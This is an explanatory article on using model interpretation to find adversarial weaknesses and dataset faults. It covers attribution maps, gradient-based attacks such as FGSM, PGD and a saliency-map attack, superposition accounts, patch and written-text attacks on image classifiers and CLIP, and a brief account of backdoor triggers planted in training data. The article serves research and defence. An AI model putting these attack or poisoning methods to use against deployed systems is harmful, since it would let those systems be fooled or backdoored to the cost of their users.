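# Using model interpretation to find adversarial weaknesses and dataset errors

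## How models are inspected, and what blind spots and dataset errors are

Model interpretation, also called interpretability, is the study of how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its answers. Developers choose a training procedure and a set of examples, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. Nobody writes the rules the model follows. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, each example is an input together with a label, the recorded right answer. Developers then evaluate the trained model on a test set of labelled examples that they held back from training. The test score measures how often the model is right but not why, and a model can be right for reasons that don't hold outside the test set.

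In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker can use an interpretation to find a model's weakness, and a developer can use the same interpretation to repair the weakness first. Many weaknesses begin as faults in the training examples.

### Ways of inspecting a model

Early interpretability research favoured small models that people could read directly, such as decision trees. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), larger networks led researchers to ask why a model had made a particular decision, and later how it solved a whole class of problems. Attribution maps come from the work on single decisions, while most methods for examining a network's internal parts come from the later work.

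An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word) a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. People usually view it as a heatmap. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compare several ways of computing the scores, of which gradient times input is among the simplest:

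Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of part i, S(x) is the model's score for the class in question, and ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ rises with everything else fixed. Part i counted towards the class if Rᵢ is positive and against it if Rᵢ is negative.

Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ turns a measure of how sensitive the output is to an input into an estimate of how much that input contributed. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment. But if a person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. In a deep network, the effect of one part of the input depends on the others, so the formula gives only an approximation,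 and different attribution methods can disagree. Occlusion, a slower alternative, blanks out one part at a time and measures how far the score moves. Some attribution methods produce maps that do not depend on the model at all.

Attention weights exist only in some networks, mainly transformers, the design behind most language models. When a transformer layer processes one position in a text, it draws on other positions, and attention weights set how much it draws on each. Anyone with access to the model can record these weights as it runs. But a word's attention weight doesn't measure its effect on the answer, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead.

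Other methods start from neurons, the network's internal units. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, for every input. A researcher can visualise a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share, or by optimising an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the images that most activated a random combination of neurons had just as much in common as those that most activated a single neuron. Later work also found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use the word "feature" for any property of the input that a network represents internally, whether as a neuron or as a direction in its activations (a particular weighted combination of many neurons).

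A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. For example, to find out whether an image network represents printed text, the researcher records its activations on images with and without text, then fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues note two limits. A probe can find only properties that someone thought to look for. A successful probe also shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show whether the network uses it to produce the answer.

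Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need such a list of properties. An SAE is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many, then rebuilds the activations from those few. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable property, which people or language models can then label by looking at the inputs that activate it. The rebuilt activations lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that used an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

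Another tool, the influence score, estimates how much a single training example raised or lowered the model's loss (a measure of its error) on a given input.

### Adversarial examples, blind spots and spurious cues

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They changed photographs by amounts that people can hardly see, an average of about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a well-known image classifier then labelled a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. Many researchers still use the term only for small changes like these. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that lies very close to a real one and makes the model give the wrong output.

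The change does not have to be small. Liu and colleagues distinguish perturbation attacks, which shift the whole input slightly, from replacement attacks, which cover part of it with a pattern, such as specially designed glasses that defeat face recognition. The glossary definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers both, because it requires only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

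A blind spot needs no attacker. It is a kind of input on which a model fails predictably and which its ordinary test set does not reveal. For image classifiers, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define it as a set of images that people can describe as one kind and on which the model does much worse than on the remaining data. The first condition does real work. A random pile of misclassified images has a terrible error rate, but nobody could use it to predict the next failure. The average score conceals the problem easily: if a kind of image makes up 2% of the test set, complete failure on it costs two percentage points. (Szegedy and colleagues also wrote of "blind spots", but meant the pockets around ordinary images where adversarial examples lie.)

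Many blind spots come from a spurious cue, a property that correlates with a label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this precisely by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries none when the model is in use. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on both the training data and where the model will be used.

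Researchers call a model that gets right answers by relying on such a cue a Clever Hans model, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Both the markers and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. They say this sort of failure is common because networks tend to prefer simple cues that are easy to fit, and because the test set often comes from the same collection as the training set, so the cue is present there too and the score stays high. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), neither larger models nor self-supervised training, which learns from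 data without human labels, removes the problem.

### Three faults in a dataset

A label error is a training or test example whose recorded answer is wrong. People mislabel examples, annotation tools fail and files get corrupted. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) distinguishes symmetric errors, where the true label is equally likely to be replaced by any other, from asymmetric ones, which favour a specific wrong class. Asymmetric errors seem more worrying because a model can learn a consistent mistake. Plumb and colleagues created blind spots by training networks to detect squares in artificial images and giving wrong training labels to every image of a chosen kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate on other images but almost never correct on the chosen kind.

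Such errors also occur in well-known datasets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document dataset, cites earlier findings of label errors in text, image and document collections, and notes that correcting a test set's labels can change how models rank. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) examined MNIST and CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, as originally published. Its method adjusts a trained model to undo the effect of label noise, and records the first 64 training examples whose predictions move away from their labels. Many of these looked mislabelled or ambiguous. The rest were only unusual, so a person still needs to check the flagged examples.

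A spurious cue is an irrelevant property that occurs too often with a particular label across the dataset as a whole. Every label can still be correct, in which case checking them one by one will find no errors.

Planted or malformed examples should not be in the dataset in their present form. Some are accidental, such as anomalous records from a faulty collection script, and others are deliberate. In a backdoor attack, also called a trojan, someone plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small white square, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would notice the odd behaviour. An ordinary test set is therefore unlikely to contain it.

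These faults can look alike from outside. An attacker who can alter only the labels creates what look like label errors, and a backdoor trigger acts much like a spurious cue added on purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores photographs to identify those that show a horse. Each score starts at −2.5. The classifier adds 2 if it detects the shape of a horse and 3 if it detects a printed tag in the corner, then labels the photograph "horse" if the total is above zero. The numbers are invented, but Delzer and Bender mention a real classifier that relied on a copyright tag in horse photographs.

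| Photograph | Shape | Tag | Constant | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | horse (right) |
| Horse without tag | 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | not a horse (wrong) |
| Car with tag | 0 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | horse (wrong) |
| Car without tag | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | not a horse (right) |

Suppose the test set has 100 photographs of horses and 100 of cars, and a tag is printed on 96 of the horse photographs and none of the car photographs. A classifier that labels a photograph "horse" only when it has a tag gets 196 of 200 right, or 98%. It misses every horse in photographs from a source that prints no tags.

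Reading one weight is enough to expose the weakness. The tag has a weight of 3, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5 on its own, while the shape of a horse has a weight of only 2. The model therefore misses horses without tags, which is a blind spot, and anyone can make an adversarial example by pasting a tag onto a picture of a car.

An attribution map would reveal the model's reliance on the tag only in a photograph that has one. For a tagged horse, gradient times input gives 2 to the shape and 3 to the tag. For an untagged horse, it gives 2 to the shape and 0 to the tag, because there is no tag to score, so the map doesn't show that the missing tag caused the mistake. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* lists this inability to highlight the absence of something among the gaps in attribution methods.

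The weight doesn't show where the weakness came from, so the developer looks for the tag in the training photographs. If nearly all the horse photographs have it and no car photographs do, perhaps because one photographer supplied most of the horse photographs, the cause is a spurious cue. Photographs of cars that have the tag and are labeled "horse" would suggest that the labels are mistakes or that someone planted them.

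### From inspection to repair

The weights in a real network are not labelled, so a researcher who finds a feature that responds to tags has interpreted some numbers and may be mistaken. An explanation is only a hypothesis until it is tested, and Sharkey and colleagues find that researchers in their field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They describe the work as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and go back if it fails. The test is whether the explanation predicts what the network will do. One way to run it is to build an adversarial example by hand from the explanation.

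The cycle for finding and fixing weaknesses has five steps: inspect the model, form a hypothesis, confirm it on new inputs, repair the fault and test again. In the horse example, the hypothesis is that a tag alone produces the answer "horse". To confirm it, the developer pastes tags onto new photographs of cars and removes them from new photographs of horses. Pasting a different patch of the same size would also be sensible, in case any patch has the same effect.

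The developer might repair the model by adding photographs of untagged horses and tagged cars, correctly labeled, and retraining. Suppose the shape now adds 4 to the score and the tag adds 0.5, with the constant unchanged. An untagged horse then scores 1.5 and a tagged car −2, both correct. The developer still has to test again on photographs that played no part in the repair, since the retrained model may have picked up another cue, such as grass behind the horses. An interpretation tool must also beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method, to show that it adds something. Here, a plain test on photographs from a second source would have revealed the missed horses without looking inside the model, though it would not have identified the tag as the cause.

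## Why an explanation of a model can point to attacks on it

In the horse classifier, the tag's weight of 3 explained the model's answers and pointed to an attack. Researchers have shown, under differing assumptions, that explanations of other models can point to attacks too. They have also proposed reasons why trained networks have such weaknesses.

### The gradient as explanation and attack

Start with a model whose score for a class is a weighted sum of its n inputs:

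S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The gradient for input i is its weight wᵢ, so a developer who ranks inputs by the size of their gradients is ranking them by weight. Now suppose an attacker changes each input by a small amount δᵢ. The constant b cancels, and the score moves by

S(x + δ) − S(x) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

To do the most damage, the attacker makes this sum as negative as possible. If no input may move by more than ε, the best change is δᵢ = −ε × sign(wᵢ), which lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. The score falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the limit is instead on the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared δᵢ), the best change is proportional to −w, so inputs with larger weights move further. An attacker who can alter only a few inputs, each by the same amount, should change those at the top of the developer's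 ranking.

Tiny changes to an input can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker changes each pixel's value by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 3.92. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.14, because most of the effects would cancel out.

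This match holds for the gradient itself but not for gradient times input, which assigns a score of 0 to any black pixel (value 0), even when that pixel is the best one to brighten.

In a deep network the gradient differs from one input to the next. Liu and colleagues extend the argument by treating the network as roughly linear close to a given input x₀:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀)

Here f is the probability the network gives the correct class, and w is its gradient at x₀. An early attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the training loss. With the usual loss, that direction is the sign of −w, so the attack uses the importance scores with their signs reversed. The approximation gets worse as the change grows, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, a widely used attack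 of this kind, also pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit.

All this requires the model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe a method that works without them. An attacker fits a simpler, interpretable model to the target's outputs and attacks the simpler model, since an attack that fools one model often fools another.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the saliency map, until then a tool for visualisation, to attack a network. For each pixel they computed α, the rate at which the output for the attacker's target class rises as the pixel's value increases, and β, the combined rate for all the other classes. A pixel scores α × |β| if α is positive and β is negative, and 0 otherwise. Their program increases the values of the best-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until the network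 gives the target class or too many pixels have changed. Few single pixels met both conditions, so they scored pairs by adding the two pixels' rates. A pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 fails alone, as does one with α = −0.5 and β = −6, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meet both conditions.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack made the model predict the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The attack is now mainly of historical interest. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per image, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) already describes the method as very slow. A likely reason is that it searches over pairs of input values. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and about 11 billion pairs.

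### Explanations and counterexamples

A gradient describes a network only near one input. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses strict definitions to link explanations and counterexamples across all inputs. An explanation of an answer is a set of feature values that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of the set does the same. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different answer. The paper proves that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two sets give different values to at least one feature.

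To prove this, suppose an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict. Then some input could have all the values in both, and the model would have to give it two different answers. That is impossible if the model gives exactly one answer to each input. The proof assumes that every combination of values is a possible input, including combinations that no camera would record.

Suppose a classifier outputs "horse" when "tag OR (shape AND mane)" is true, where 1 means a feature is present and 0 means it is absent. "Horse" has two explanations, {tag=1} and {shape=1, mane=1}, and two counterexamples, {tag=0, shape=0} and {tag=0, mane=0}. The table lists the feature on which each explanation conflicts with each counterexample.

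| Explanation | Against {tag=0, shape=0} | Against {tag=0, mane=0} |
|---|---|---|
| {tag=1} | tag | tag |
| {shape=1, mane=1} | shape | mane |

Anyone who has all the explanations can work out the counterexamples. To rule out "horse", a set of values must contradict both explanations. Only tag=0 contradicts the first, and either shape=0 or mane=0 contradicts the second, which gives exactly the two counterexamples above. Applying the same procedure to the counterexamples recovers the explanations.

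To construct an attack on a particular input, Ignatiev and colleagues find the counterexample that requires the smallest change to that input, and make only that change. For example, a photograph might show a horse with a tag and its mane out of frame. The counterexample {tag=0, mane=0} differs from this input only in the tag, so removing the tag makes the classifier miss the horse. For a car without a tag, the classifier answers "not a horse", so the explanations of "horse" are now the counterexamples. The one that requires the smallest change is {tag=1}, so an attacker can add a tag to make the classifier answer "horse".

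Not every counterexample reveals a mistake. If someone replaces the horse with a car and removes the tag, the counterexample {tag=0, shape=0} applies, and the classifier is right to change its answer. The logic lists the ways to change an answer, but a person has to judge which of them reveal mistakes.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the earlier result from a later theorem about a single input. The later theorem relates the values in that input that are enough to fix the model's answer to the values that can change the answer if altered. For the tagged horse without a visible mane, the tag alone fixes the answer, and altering only the tag is enough to change it.

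Ignatiev and colleagues tested their theorem on small networks that distinguished handwritten 5s from 6s. They made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary, with 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6. The 5 had 20 explanations, each consisting of one black pixel. Any counterexample therefore had to contradict all 20 explanations. The only counterexample did so by making all 20 pixels white, which led the network to classify the image as a 6.

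The patches were small because exact explanations take a lot of computation. The algorithm repeatedly uses a solver to check whether a set of values guarantees an answer. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The number of explanations can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing counterexamples first and deriving an explanation from them is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Attacks can also help. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) presents a method that generates batches of adversarial examples with few changed inputs, each of which narrows the search for an explanation. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), exact explanations of neural networks were still a serious computational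 challenge, and researchers were using verification software to approximate them.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

Gradients and counterexamples help an attacker find a weakness in a finished model, but they don't account for its origin. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many weaknesses to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

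E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is a fragile pattern. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so the model learns fragile patterns along with features like ears and tails.

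To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network placed it in another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

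In a second, more convincing version of the experiment, the new class depended on the old one, so every cat, for example, became a "deer". A network that learned from the visible animal would call cats deer and do badly on normal photographs. The network still classified 43.7% of them correctly, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, which must have contained patterns that also occur in real deer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

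A fragile pattern still predicts the label in new images, so it is neither a label error nor a spurious cue in the sense defined earlier. Checking the dataset would find nothing to correct, and a model that stops using such patterns may lose accuracy. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, a normally trained network got 94.1% of unaltered test images right, while one trained on attacked images (adversarial training) got 87.8%.

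Removing fragile patterns from the data has had limited success. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on them produced a network with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the new network resisted only weak attacks. It kept 42.2% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the new network had gone back to using fragile patterns, even though its training images came from a robust one.

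Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that fragile patterns cause every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many have other causes, and call these adversarial bugs. They attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that also changed the other four networks' answers had probably used a pattern in the data, while one that hardly affected them had probably used a quirk of the first network. By their loosest cut-off, quirks accounted for 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

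They also designed attacks to leave the other networks' answers unchanged. Networks trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8% on normal photographs, about the same as guessing, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful to learn. The attacks were fragile too. Random flips, crops and similar edits returned about 86% of the images to their correct class, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks.

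### Interference between features

The other main account starts from how networks store features. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features than that if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from any given input, so the overlaps rarely matter.

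Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the strength at which a network reads feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features, aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions of length 1. Suppose ten other features each overlap the target by 0.1. One of them at full strength adds 0.1 to the reading, and a network can ignore that by subtracting, say, 0.3 from every reading. But if all ten are active together, they add 10 × 0.1 = 1, exactly what the target would contribute at full strength. The later layers cannot tell the difference. A hundred such features at a tenth of full strength have the same effect, which may be why adversarial changes look like noise: they stir up many features that are related to the target only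 by overlap.

Overlap is hard to avoid in ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, uses 512 numbers to choose among 1,000 classes, and that the language model Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 pieces of text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected this overlap to attacks. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability rose in step with the number of features per dimension, though the paper offers only tentative views on whether the same holds in practice. Stevinson and colleagues built a toy task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contained several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

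They derived the most damaging change mathematically and compared it with the changes that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. This close match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the derived change is the gradient, as in the first derivation above, and projected gradient descent follows gradients.

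Their control experiment is stronger evidence. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They also varied how the inputs occurred together in training. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and an attack on one worked on another 5% of the time. This rose to 33% when they linked the inputs in pairs. It reached 98% with a pattern that linked all the classes, because the networks had learned almost the same arrangement.

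They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had only two numbers for CIFAR-10's ten classes, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten numbers. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 numbers to 100. The result is therefore clearest in networks that the researchers compressed unusually hard, and the two-number classifier was only 58.7% accurate. Networks without a narrow layer had the same problem when strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, led them to use only a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough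 to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons. More superposition made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition, although adversarial training could have simplified the activations in some other way.

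In the last stage of ResNet-18, images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Images attacked by the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. Some attacks therefore activate many more features, but counting active features isn't a reliable way to detect an attack.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart. Both predict that attacks will transfer between networks trained on similar data, because those networks would share either fragile patterns or an arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis also argue that a new network can learn from the mislabelled photographs because the alterations activate mixtures of features that are useful on normal images. By the same reasoning, an attack through shared overlaps would count as a pattern in the data under Crawford and colleagues' test with four other networks. The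 accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself, given the changes an attacker may make, while Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on the network, so the same feature could be safe in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer.

### Weaknesses that people can and cannot name

Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, used overlap to design an attack that a person can understand. They trained a small digit classifier that passed its features through a layer of only two numbers, then plotted the features' directions and found that those for 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. When they added together the images that most activated one feature for 3 and one for 0, the classifier confidently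 classified the sum as a 5. A second branch of the same model, which skipped the narrow layer, weakly favoured 3. They then drew a mixture of a 3 and a 0 by hand to exploit the same overlap. They don't claim that this explains ordinary adversarial examples, and a two-number layer is far narrower than any layer in a large model. Copy-paste attacks, made by pasting one natural image into another, also rely on features that a person can recognise.

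Many weaknesses have no such description. Projected gradient descent finds them without anyone knowing what the altered pixels represent, and a list of those pixels would mean little to a developer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on fragile patterns, its explanations cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. An attribution map that highlights only a cat's ears and tail may omit part of what the model used. Liu and colleagues conclude that a strange explanation is evidence of a weakness, but a sensible one doesn't show that the model is safe.

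## Attacks designed by reading the network

Wilkinson and Anley fooled a very small classifier with a drawing they designed from its internal features. Other researchers have similarly inspected full-sized networks, predicted a particular mistake and built an input to cause it. Most worked with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the results are copy-paste attacks, so anyone can see what changed.

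### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, inspected InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations of one layer's neurons at one random position in each image. A program placed similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activations and optimised an artificial image to produce that average. The resulting atlas is a sheet of these small images, or icons, with fur in one area, water in another and text in a third.

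They also estimated how much each cell contributed to each class, using gradient times input on the cell's activations instead of on pixels. To compare two classes, they ordered the icons from those that most favoured one class to those that most favoured the other.

Carter and colleagues, who made the atlases at OpenAI and Google, compared "frying pan" with "wok" and saw icons that looked like noodles on the wok side. They therefore pasted noodles into a corner of frying-pan photographs, which fools the model 45% of the time, according to OpenAI. They suspect that the training set has more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. That would make noodles a spurious cue, but confirming it would require counting the photographs.

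Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a different kind of mistake. One icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The network also seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to recognise a scuba diver's air tank, which suggested a way to change its answer from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". These mistakes can occur without a fault in the dataset, because the network may have learned one detector that works well enough for two things. OpenAI reports that some attacks of this kind worked up to 93% of the time.

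Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 images of the original class. The patches changed the model's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the most effective corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, since any patch might work by hiding part of the whale.

These images came from the training set, and the researchers tested only one network. They report that some comparisons between classes suggested no attack and that some icons they tried had no effect. Patches optimised directly to fool the network work far more reliably. The researchers expect another method would be better for finding such patches systematically, although the atlas first led them to look.

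### Formulas for single neurons

A person has to interpret the icons in an atlas. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had a program describe each neuron with a logical formula instead. Their main network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They ran it on photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects, parts and colours, and marked the areas where each neuron was most active (the top 0.5% of its activations). The program then looked for the formula whose areas best matched the neuron's, using this score:

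IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels and "water" covers 150, with 50 in common. The score is 50/200, or 0.25. If 60 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on none of them, "water AND NOT blue" covers 90 pixels and scores 50/140, or 0.36. The program builds formulas by adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten highest-scoring formulas at each step.

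An earlier method, which allowed only one concept per neuron, had labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula showed that it detected sports fields other than football fields. The average score across all neurons rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, so even the long formulas are loose descriptions. Mu and Andreas also checked 128 neurons by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

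The neurons fed directly into the network's final layer, so the weight between a neuron and a class showed how much the neuron contributed to that class. One neuron that contributed to "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas therefore made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, and the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room".

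They then tried the same pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. Blue water fooled many of the networks, which suggests a bias in the shared training data. The igloo did not have the same effect across them, so it probably exploited a quirk of the network they had inspected. Crawford and colleagues later used the same reasoning to separate patterns in the data from adversarial bugs. Developers can use this check to decide whether to look for a fault in the data.

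Mu and Andreas built these examples by hand and give no overall success rate, but they varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small. An attack meant to make the network label a street as a "fire escape" was less reliable.

### Attacks with written words

The best-known attack of this kind needs only a pen and paper. It works on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which learned to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A developer can also classify images by training a linear probe on the image network's activations.

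In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) visualised neurons near the end of the image network and recorded which pictures of English words activated each one most. Many neurons responded to a subject in any form. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

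This suggested that writing could activate a neuron in place of the object. The researchers put false handwritten labels on household objects, and CLIP often gave the answer written on the label. To measure the effect, they printed a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed CLIP's top answer to the intended class.

They found three of the texts by reading neurons and the other six by a search that tried short ImageNet class names without looking inside the model. The table gives the success rates for four of the nine, measured with linear probes.

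| Text added | Intended answer | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | Reading a neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Reading a neuron | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | piggy bank | Reading a neuron | 36.4% |

The texts covered 7% to 8.5% of the pixels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* puts the most successful attacks at 97%.

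Searching through class names was a fair comparison for reading the neurons, and it found twice as many attacks. Four rates are too few to show which approach found stronger ones. Reading the neurons led to texts that the search would have missed, such as "meow" and a row of dollar signs, which aren't class names. It is also unclear how much the general idea depended on looking inside CLIP, because someone could have noticed from its answers alone that it used text to classify images. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read and with proposing the attacks once they knew that it used text in this way.

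### Written words and newer models

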